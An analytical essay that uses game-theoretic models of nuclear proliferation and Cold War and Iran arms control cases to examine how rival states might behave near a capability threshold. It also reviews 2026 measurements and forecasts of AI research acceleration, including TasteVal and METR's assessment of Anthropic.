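The spread of nuclear weapons is the closest historical case of rivals approaching a capability threshold. A state becomes much harder to attack once it acquires the bomb, so the payoff jumps at a known point. Developing the bomb usually takes years, and rivals see only part of the work through spies, satellites and inspectors. Governments have known since 1945 that such a weapon is possible.

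### Waiting until the bomb seems close

Bas and Coe model this situation in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). An earlier version, also by both of them, is a chapter of Coe's dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012).

State A has nuclear weapons and state B wants them. B has to complete two stages, which in simplified terms are producing the material for a bomb and building a working weapon from it. In each year of effort, B succeeds in producing the material with probability ε. Once it has the material, it finishes a weapon with probability λ a year, and it may complete both stages in the same year. Until B succeeds, A has a probability σ each year of learning which stage B has reached, and otherwise learns nothing. If B succeeds, A finds out at once, for instance from a test explosion.

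Without a deal, B always keeps trying, because a bomb would force A to concede more in every later dispute. A can tolerate the programme or go to war to end it. As in Powell's model, p is A's chance of winning a war now and δ is the weight on next year. A's chance falls to p_n once B has the bomb, and the yearly costs of war are c_A and c_B, as fractions of the benefits in dispute. If A knows that B has the material, it attacks when

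[δλ/(1 − δ)] × [(p − p_n) − (c_A + c_B)] > 1 − p + c_A.

The left side is the lasting gain from preventing the shift in power, less the losses from war, weighted by the chance that B is about to succeed. The right side is what A gives up this year by fighting. Unlike in Powell's condition, the shift is not certain to arrive next year.

With p = 0.8, p_n = 0.5, c_A = c_B = 0.05 and δ = 0.95, A attacks if B's chance of finishing a weapon within the year is above about 7%. While B still lacks the material, that chance is only ε times λ, so A can usually wait.

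A often doesn't know what stage B has reached. The table shows A's suspicion under Coe's formula if B has a 30% chance of mastering the material each year.

| Years without news or a bomb test | Chance that B has the material, if finishing a weapon is hard (λ = 10%) | The same chance, if finishing is easy (λ = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 18% |
| 3 | 60% | 32% |
| 5 | 77% | 38% |
| 10 | 94% | 42% |

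The absence of a test is reassuring if finishing a weapon is easy, because B would probably have tested one by now if it had the material. If finishing is hard, B could have had the material for years without managing to use it.

A attacks when it learns that B has the material, or when it grows too suspicious. Much then depends on luck. B may succeed before A expects it, which is how Coe explains the Soviet bomb of 1949. A may also hear nothing for so long that it attacks while B is still at the beginning, which Bas and Coe call a "mistaken" war. Or A can learn in time that B has made little progress. Coe suggests that this happened with Iraq in the 1990s, when the United States prepared for war until inspectors found that Iraq's programmes were still rudimentary.

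The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits less well. In a mistaken war of this kind, B is trying to get the bomb and A is wrong only about B's progress, but Iraq apparently had no active programme.

Better intelligence can make proliferation more likely. Suppose A attacks after one year without news, with ε at 30% and λ at 20%. Raising σ from 10% to 50% lowers the chance of a mistaken war from 68% to 54%, but it raises B's chance of getting the bomb from 6% to 9%, because each reassuring report gives B another year to work. Proliferation becomes more likely mainly when intelligence is poor and A is impatient. In most other cases, better intelligence lets A catch B in time.

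### The test against past programmes

One of the tests by Bas and Coe covers 22 episodes. They count a programme again if it effectively had to restart, so some countries appear more than once. They judged how close each programme seemed mostly from American intelligence estimates, which Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had compiled for a study of why the United States failed to predict nuclear programmes. They classed a programme as "nearing success" if the low end of the estimate's most likely range was four years or less.

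The data on attacks came mainly from *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), which recorded when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, other states' nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. Bas and Coe conclude that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain the character and outcome of most confrontations between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker. They note that earlier studies had found otherwise.

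With so few episodes, individual coding decisions matter a lot. Bas and Coe use American estimates in place of those of Israel and other possible attackers. The compilation did not cover seven of the 22 episodes, so they judged these themselves. They also assumed, without declassified records, that the United States seriously considered attacking Libya in 2003 and that it or Israel considered attacking Iran in 2003 and 2005. They report that the results hold without these assumptions, and also without six episodes in which perhaps nobody would ever have attacked, such as those of Australia and Brazil.

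Two of the best-known attacks, Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and of a Syrian reactor in 2007, fit the theory badly. Coe's dissertation presents both as cases where the attacker discovered that a programme had reached its late stage. The later coding puts both programmes clearly in the early stage, since neither country had finished a suitable reactor. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, agrees that neither state was close to building a bomb. He points out that each programme depended on one main facility, so Israel had only one target to destroy. An attacker may therefore strike years before the threshold because it expects the programme to become harder to destroy.

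### Early deals and late deals

A could also offer B concessions to stop its programme. In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe predict that the states are likely to make such a deal either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, but not in between.

A deal is possible only if the states would otherwise end up in a damaging conflict. If A would tolerate the programme, there is no damage to avoid, so A could not offer B anything extra without making itself worse off.

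In a late deal, A can credibly threaten immediate war. In Coe's dissertation, B can be trusted to comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)](c_A + c_B) ≥ λ(p − p_n),

where τ is the chance that A detects a year of cheating. The right side is B's temptation, the chance of success times the gain in power. The left side is the most that A can threaten to take away, weighted by the chance that A finds out.

In the example with p = 0.8, B would get 15% of the disputed benefits if it had no programme. A would rather fight than give B more than 25%. The table shows what a late deal requires between these limits.

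| B's yearly chance of finishing a weapon | Smallest share that keeps B honest, if A detects 80% of cheating | Detection needed for any deal to work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 22% |
| 20% | 22% | 50% |
| 30% | 25.5% (more than A will pay) | 86% |

B can demand more as it gets closer, until no acceptable payment is enough. Above a yearly chance of one in three, the deal would fail even with perfect detection.

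An early deal is enforced more weakly, since Bas and Coe expect A to answer a violation with sanctions rather than immediate conflict, but A also concedes less. The prospect of a late deal can prevent an early one. Suppose that A offers B 17% now, and that B expects 22% from a late deal or 15% if the dispute ends in war. Ignoring the delay, B should refuse the early offer if it thinks the chance of a late deal is above about 29%. A could threaten never to make a late deal, but B knows that A would prefer one to war when the time came.

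Coe suggests that A might still carry out its threat in order to protect its reputation, since giving one cheat a better deal would encourage other states to cheat. The lack of deals in the middle may be because A's threat of immediate attack is not yet believable, while B is already close enough to the better offer to wait for it.

Bas and Coe report that the historical record of deals supports their predictions. The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea looks like a late deal. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later said that officials had been prepared to risk war to stop the programme. According to Lawrence, the agreement prevented American military action but collapsed in 2002. Bas and Coe infer from the intelligence record that by 2001 the United States believed North Korea had obtained nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s. A late deal can therefore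 come too late to keep a country from getting nuclear weapons. But one case cannot establish that deals are rare in the middle of a programme, and there have been so few nuclear deals that reclassifying two or three could change the pattern.

In Spaniel's (2019) model, by contrast, the state that expects to lose power sometimes offers concessions immediately, and the rising state accepts them at once. This happens when building the bomb is neither too expensive to be worthwhile for the rising state nor threatening enough to make its rival attack. These deals last because the rising state would start building if the concessions stopped. Building weapons is costly in Spaniel's model, whereas Coe's main model treats the cost as negligible. A state that saves money by not building has a reason to settle early even if nobody threatens it.

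### Attacks and bargaining power along the way

Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012), in *Conventional Wisdom?*, studied armed conflict in general between 1945 and 2001. They found that other states are more likely to attack a country the closer it gets to nuclear weapons, especially over territory. Once it has them, the risk drops sharply, but not below the risk for states that never sought the bomb.

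This is roughly the pattern the bargaining models predict around a threshold. But Sobek and colleagues compare countries that chose to build weapons with those that did not, and a government may hurry its programme because it already fears an attack. Coe also criticises statistical studies that count every year of the same rivalry as a nearly independent observation. A state's suspicion of its rival this year depends on what it has seen in earlier years, so such studies can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The drop in risk after acquisition is uncertain too. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) reports that studies of how nuclear weapons affect conflict between states have had mixed results.

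Fuhrmann and Kreps put more weight on hostility between states than on progress in a nuclear programme. In their analysis, a history of violent conflict between two states was a strong predictor of attack, with an estimated effect nearly three times its standard error. A later team reproduced this estimate from the original data and code. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers.

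Fuhrmann's own survey of cases complicates that last finding. The United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because of the military costs, and India called off a strike on Pakistan partly because it feared condemnation. One possible explanation is that the data include both states that attacked and states that seriously considered attacking but gave up. Hostility could determine which programmes a rival would ever attack, while a programme's progress could influence when the rival would attack.

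In *Threatening Proliferation*, Volpe (2018) argues that a nuclear programme gives a state the most bargaining power over the United States when the state first becomes able to produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb needs. He calls this point the "Goldilocks zone". Before then, the state's threat to build a bomb is weak. Later the threat is stronger, but the state's promise to stop is harder to believe, because mature programmes are difficult to reverse and the state has to do more to prove its good intentions.

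This seems to contradict the prediction that late deals are the most generous. The disagreement may be partly about labels. In Coe's model, a state that has just learned to produce fissile material has already entered the dangerous stage, so Volpe's zone could be the beginning of Bas and Coe's late period. The two accounts also measure different things. A may have to offer B more in a late deal to keep B honest, yet be less likely to make one because it doubts B's promise. Volpe also includes American allies. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea used the possibility of building a bomb to demand military help, and the United States was very unlikely to attack them.

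### How far the nuclear record applies to AI

There are few cases, and the data include only states that chose to start a programme. A state that expected an attack may never have started one, so the data undercount the cases in which deterrence worked. Coe adds that chance plays such a large part in his model that a few dozen histories could not reliably separate the effects of, for example, the costs of war and the speed of a programme.

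The nuclear cases also usually involve a stronger state enforcing restraint on a weaker one. In Coe's simulations, the enforcing state has at least a 70% chance of winning a war before its target has the bomb, and it has nothing left to build itself. Two leading AI states would each be monitoring the other while deciding whether to race. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival would risk such severe retaliation that the threat behind a late deal might not be credible. Each state could threaten to resume racing instead, but, as in the repeated games, that threat weakens near the threshold. Reputation might also help less, since a state with only one serious AI rival has few future cheaters to deter.

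Nuclear progress is easier to judge than AI progress because a bomb requires fissile material, and inspectors can look for the plants that produce it. Nobody has a list of the steps that lead to automated AI research or to a decisive military capability. Coe argues that extra steps would not change his basic result as long as A would tolerate some of them and attack at others, but this assumes A can tell the tolerable steps from the ones that would trigger an attack.

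An AI programme might succeed without any visible event like a nuclear test, which matters a great deal for the suspicion table. If B has a 30% chance a year of clearing the early hurdle and a 50% chance of clearing the last one, and success is invisible, then after three years without news A should think there is a 49% chance that B has already finished. After five years the chance is 73%. The silence that alarms A could then mean that B has already crossed the threshold, and a preventive attack could come too late.

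A bomb programme also costs money for years before it delivers anything, while AI systems earn revenue during development. The early deals Spaniel describes would therefore be harder to reproduce for AI, because they work partly by sparing the rising state the expense of building.

Rapid AI progress could make an early deal either more or less likely. Coe treats one round of his model as three months to a year, roughly the time the United States would need to decide on an attack and carry it out. If an AI programme could go from unremarkable to decisive in that time, the rivals would have no time to negotiate a late deal. A state could then no longer refuse an early deal in the hope of a better offer, though it might still refuse in the hope of winning the race.

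## Arms control cases before and after a technical threshold

Most of the nuclear programmes that Bas and Coe studied set a strong state against a weaker one. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also tried to restrain each other, and both had weapons to give up, as two leading AI states would. Their attempts included limits on multiple-warhead missiles, nuclear tests and biological weapons. In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, negotiators used an estimate of Iran's distance from a threshold to set the terms.

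Restraint can end when a state breaks limits it has accepted, when another party leaves the agreement, or when a state outside the agreement attacks.

### Multiple-warhead missiles

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, lets one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. One such missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gave both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis. The United States began flight-testing MIRVs in August 1968.

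A ban on multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) also became harder to verify once testing ended. Satellites and radar could observe flight tests, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a deployed missile carried, and the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) explains that the United States and the Soviet Union could therefore ban MIRVs only if they agreed before either had tested enough to field them.

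American officials knew roughly how much time they had to limit MIRVs. By June 1969 the United States had tested them on land-based missiles seven times and planned 21 more tests within a year. Senator Edward Brooke had already asked President Nixon to propose a moratorium on testing. Gerard Smith, who led the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted both sides to "stop where we are" on MIRVs and missile defences. His agency warned that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles. Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan to the Soviet negotiators.

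In April 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban that exempted the work it still needed to do. The American offer banned testing and deployment but not production, and it required on-site inspections. The Soviet offer banned production and deployment but not testing, and it did not require inspections. Kieninger concludes that the White House designed its proposal to satisfy Congress and be rejected by the Soviets.

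Even a fair offer to ban MIRVs might have failed by 1970. In the March 1970 State Department memorandum *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Spiers (1970) advised that the United States could already stop testing and still deploy MIRVs with confidence. The Soviet Union might therefore reject a ban that prevented it from catching up. A halt to flight tests in early 1968 would have left neither side with a tested MIRV, but a halt in 1970 would have preserved an American lead.

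The SALT accords of May 1972 limited missile launchers and missile defences. According to an official history from the U.S. Defense Department, they did not limit MIRVs or warheads, and they let the Soviet Union keep more launchers to offset American technology. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, tried to freeze Soviet tests of land-based MIRVs while the United States kept its own MIRVs, but the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev refused. Late bargaining produced only a high ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers for each side, provisionally agreed in November 1974.

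Historians disagree about how good the early opportunity to ban MIRVs was. Michael Krepon (*Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age*, Arms Control Wonk, 2016) doubts that verification was the real obstacle, since an official advisory committee had told Nixon that the United States could monitor a flight-test ban without inspectors. He gives more weight to the Soviet build-up of 200 to 300 missiles a year and to the American wish to be able to hit Soviet forces. Kissinger's aide William Hyland later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the talks, but doubted that Nixon could have won over both the Pentagon and Moscow. In 1964 the Soviet Union had rejected a freeze that would have locked in American superiority.

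The MIRV case is good evidence that the leading side may refuse to stop when it is close to a threshold, and that its rival may then insist on crossing it too. However, there was no agreement on MIRVs for either side to break.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) notes that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all tested weapons in the last weeks before the talks. The Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November, and then all three countries stopped.

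The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never agreed on inspections for a nuclear test ban. The main dispute was whether instruments outside a country could distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The American pledge not to test lapsed at the end of 1959, when Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. After that, the testing moratorium was only an informal understanding.

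A single capability threshold is hard to identify in this case because each side wanted tests for several purposes, including lighter warheads and missile defence. The Soviet Union was also behind. In 1958 Time reported a theory, passed on by the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that Soviet scientists had learned during technical talks on detecting tests how far behind they were. If the theory was right, openness gave the weaker side a new reason to keep testing.

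During the pause in testing, the United States dismantled most of its testing infrastructure, according to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) reports that the Soviet Union, meanwhile, built a large area for explosions of around 100 megatons on those Arctic islands. Building a test site did not break a promise not to test, but it shortened the time the Soviet Union would need to resume testing once it decided to.

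The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that nuclear tests would resume that autumn. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August and began testing two days later, with 45 explosions in 65 days. On 30 October it exploded the largest bomb ever, with a yield of at least 50 megatons. The bomb's designers needed only about four months to produce it, although they reused the casing of an abandoned bomb from 1956.

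The United States knew at once that the Soviet Union had broken the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961. It resumed underground tests in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, so a full response took nearly eight months. The delay between a violation and a full response can therefore be long even when detection is immediate, if the complying state has let its ability to respond decay.

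Politics explains the timing of the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing in 1961 better than technology does. The US intelligence estimate *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (U.S. State Department, 1961) found that Soviet technical reasons for testing had grown over time, and that missile defence was probably the most urgent. But it judged that no development test could change Soviet military strength within the next few months, and attributed the timing largely to the crisis over Berlin, where Western governments had refused to give way. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) also calls Berlin the real instigator, and adds that Khrushchev considered the new president, John F. Kennedy, weak. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security, according to *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*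 (American Institute of Physics).

The moratorium stopped test explosions but left scientists free to design new weapons, so untested designs accumulated and added to the technical pressure to resume testing. A pause on large AI training runs could create a similar backlog of untested ideas if research on algorithms continued.

Two years later, in 1963, the same governments agreed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which lasted. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where the governments could not agree on verification. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere, but underground testing became routine.

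### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons. American officials saw little military use for them because the weapons acted slowly, depended on the weather and added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the United States gave up little by accepting a ban. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The final text was weaker than Britain's original draft. According to a paper from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, the United States and the Soviet Union removed the draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

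Genetic engineering was about to change what biological weapons could do. Scientists first joined DNA from different organisms in 1972, and within a year they could copy the combined DNA in bacteria. Soviet scientists later used these methods to try to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains.

However, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, before it signed the convention and before these experiments. According to arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, including some in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

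Other governments took close to twenty years to detect the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

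The Soviet Union could sign the treaty and continue its biological weapons programme probably because there were no inspections. An influential group of Soviet scientists also argued for the new biology. American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme, which may have led it to believe the United States was cheating. But Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists and concluded that this deception did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. The official documents are still secret, so it is hard to know how much the leadership expected to gain from genetic engineering.

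The Soviet Union already valued these weapons more than the United States did, so the case does not fit the simple pattern in which states sign while a weapon seems useless and cheat once it becomes valuable. The United States expected little from them, which made the treaty easy to sign but was a poor guide to Soviet intentions. Genetic engineering then gave the Soviet Union more to gain from a violation it had already planned. The United States had access to the same science but did not restart an offensive programme.

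### Iran and the practical use of breakout time

In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon takes longer, perhaps several months or more than a year. Diplomats focus on the uranium because inspectors can measure it. Design work is harder to detect, since it can take place in an ordinary office.

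Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share step by step. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)].

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and p, t and f are the fractions of each that are uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its yardstick for one bomb. That is the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

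The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers, including the United States, limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 old-model centrifuges for ten years. The table assumes that each centrifuge does 0.9 separative work units a year, that the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, and that Iran has enough of each starting material.

| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Time to make one bomb's worth |
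|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0% | 14 months |
| 3.67%, the deal's limit | 64% | 5 months |
| 20% | 90% | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 98% | 10 days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes at the beginning, so a state that stops at 60% has nearly finished. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's stock of 3.67% uranium to about 200 kg, roughly a quarter of what one bomb requires. With that stock, the calculated breakout time was just under 12 months, close to the one-year target that American negotiators had set. They estimated that it had been two to three months before the deal. The extra months were meant to give inspectors time to discover a violation and governments time to respond.

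Iran was therefore close to the threshold when the parties set the terms, which moved it further away. But the limits were temporary, and President Obama said in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years, as Iran installed better centrifuges. Critics could foresee that date, and the expiry of the limits was one of President Trump's reasons for leaving the deal in May 2018, along with Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups in the region.

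The United States left the Iran nuclear deal when breakout time was about a year and inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year. It began to exceed them openly in July 2019, calling this a response to the American withdrawal. It reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April. In February 2023, a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, estimated breakout time at about 12 days.

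Israel, which had never joined the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attack began, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 looks like a preventive attack close to a threshold, but Iran's short breakout time cannot by itself explain the date, because it had been very short for more than two years. In 2024 Israel damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, which made an attack less risky. The day before the attack, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Israel said Iran was moving towards a weapon, whereas American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building one.

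The strikes damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium but also led to the loss of the information needed to calculate a breakout time. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 over an alleged weapons programme, according to *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. In June the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, insisted that inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). In September he said that inspectors had had virtually no access for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026). Tehran says this is because the war blocked the routes, according to the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda.

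In late October Grossi was still asking Iran for access. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency's latest estimate of the stockpile still dates from the day of the first attack, and that the agency cannot establish its current size, composition or location. In July Grossi had told Sputnik that he believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear sites, but inspectors could not check. Iran may now be further from a bomb than in early 2025, but its rivals are less able to tell how close it is. In the models of hidden programmes, this kind of doubt can itself lead to an attack.

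### Did the breaks cluster near thresholds?

The Iranian case contains three separate events, which the table lists individually.

| Event | Distance to the threshold | How restraint failed | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRVs, 1969–70 | United States about a year or less from finishing tests | The leader refused to stop | Soviet build-up, Pentagon opposition |
| Nuclear tests, 1961 | No clear threshold | Open defection by the Soviet Union | Berlin crisis, informal terms |
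| Biological weapons, 1971–72 | Just before genetic engineering | Secret defection by the Soviet Union | No inspections |
| Iran, 2018 | About a year | Exit by the United States | Change of president, dispute over other issues |
| Iran, from 2019 | About a year, then shrinking | Open defection by Iran | American exit and sanctions |
| Iran, June 2025 | Days or weeks | Attack by Israel, then the United States | Weakened Iranian defences |

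The MIRV decision and the 2025 attack on Iran fit the idea that danger peaks close to a threshold. The state about to gain MIRVs refused to stop, and the states that attacked Iran acted to prevent a rival's capability they feared, as the bargaining models predict. The 2018 exit from the Iran deal fits less well, because the deal was then keeping Iran about as far from a bomb as its terms required. The biological weapons case is ambiguous because the decision to cheat came close to a scientific breakthrough, but before it.

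Weak verification explains the secret defection better than the open ones. The Soviet Union could hide biological weapons because nobody could inspect its laboratories. Iran faced intrusive inspections and stayed within the nuclear deal's main limits until after the United States had left. Inspectors could show that Iran was complying, but they could not keep the United States in the deal. In 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it was ending its moratorium on nuclear tests, so better monitoring of explosions would have changed little. Earlier knowledge of its preparations, however, might have let the United States respond sooner.

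Four cases can show that each of these paths is possible, but not how common it is. If agreements were near a threshold a third of the time and broke at random times, there would still be a 41% chance that at least two of four breaks came near one. The real evidence is weaker than this calculation assumes, because the same two superpowers appear in three cases and everyone who dated the thresholds already knew the outcomes. These cases are also famous largely because restraint failed. A fair count would include less famous successes, such as the 1963 test ban and the 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit.

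## Measurements and forecasts of where the AI thresholds lie

The negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran could calculate a breakout time because engineers know how much work it takes to enrich uranium, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for AI. A government would want to know whether a capability threshold exists, where it lies, and whether a rival has already crossed it in secret. Evidence on one of these questions may not help answer the others. For example, a test could show that AI systems match human researchers without showing whether replacing the researchers would make progress suddenly speed up.

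### Testing AI systems as researchers

AI researchers have to write code and run experiments. They also need research taste, the judgement to pick good problems, design useful experiments and interpret the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the part of research taste that concerns experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 AI models eight research problems, including selecting training data for language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words. A second AI system, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results, so a model could not score well just by being a good programmer. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a processor common in AI data centres. They recruited 24 human experts, and at least two attempted each problem under the same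 limits. The best human attempt on each problem was the standard.

If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. The best model, Opus 5.5 from the AI company Anthropic, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

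Whether these results contain a step depends on how one measures them.

| Measure | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 14 months | 3 months |
| Quality of the final result | 14.6 months | 14.6 months |

At recent rates, the compute multiplier grows 16-fold a year, while the quality of the final result grows 1.8-fold, probably because improvements get harder to find late in an attempt. A model that finishes only slightly ahead of the expert may therefore have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. The compute multiplier matters more to a state with too few chips for its experiments, so two states could see the same results and reasonably disagree about how fast the payoff is rising.

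The tasks were also easier than real research in that the models could check their scores quickly and accurately. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks this could be chance. They also found no newly invented technique in 540 of the models' submissions, but the human experts' submissions contained none either, which weakens this as evidence against the models.

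TasteVal does not test how well a model chooses problems, but Anthropic has built a test that comes closer to doing so. It uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model scores well if it prefers the same proposals as experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that human researchers match the test's answers only about 77% of the time, so even experts disagree about some of them.

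Even a perfect measure of research taste would not locate the point at which AI progress sustains itself. Jaffe and Sherburn combine their trend in models' taste with an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In a fully automated laboratory, progress would sustain itself if the return to researcher quality, which measures how much progress speeds up when researchers are better, were above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put this return between 0.15 and 0.3. If a third of the research budget still went to people, the return would have to be in the upper half of that range for progress to sustain itself, and no value in the range would be enough if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The models' taste could therefore keep improving at the present rate while a laboratory remained short of the threshold.

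### Measuring the speed of progress

A more direct approach is to measure whether AI is improving faster than before. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

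METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

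AI progress can double in speed without becoming self-sustaining. If AI tools made every research team twice as productive but then gave no further gains, progress would continue at the new, faster rate. To identify a self-sustaining loop, METR would need a series of measurements showing that the speedup grew from one generation of models to the next by more than extra staff and computing power could explain. AI progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

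Anthropic's own assessments in 2026 were more reassuring. In June, the company judged that its new model, Mythos 5, was well below its engineers at AI research and was improving at the expected rate. In July, it reported that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In September, it still rated Mythos 5.1 well below its researchers and engineers.

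A model can speed up research considerably before it can replace the researchers. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for missing this possibility and for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

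The dispute is partly about a small difference in numbers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that its research had sped up by less than a factor of 2. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In November, Anthropic decided that its next model, Mythos 5.2, did not cross the acceleration threshold either. Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing METR's estimate of about 1.9. If people with access to a company's internal data can't agree whether it has passed a threshold of 2, a rival is unlikely to be able to tell from outside when it does.

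Full automation seems further off. METR (2026) thinks Mythos 5.2 probably cannot fully automate AI research, but is uncertain. Tests may become less useful as models approach that point. When METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model did too well for the results to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR had to rely on other evidence to judge that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

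### Forecasts of different events

Forecasts of advanced AI are hard to compare because many concern different events. The think tank IFP cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. It also cites a simple METR model in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

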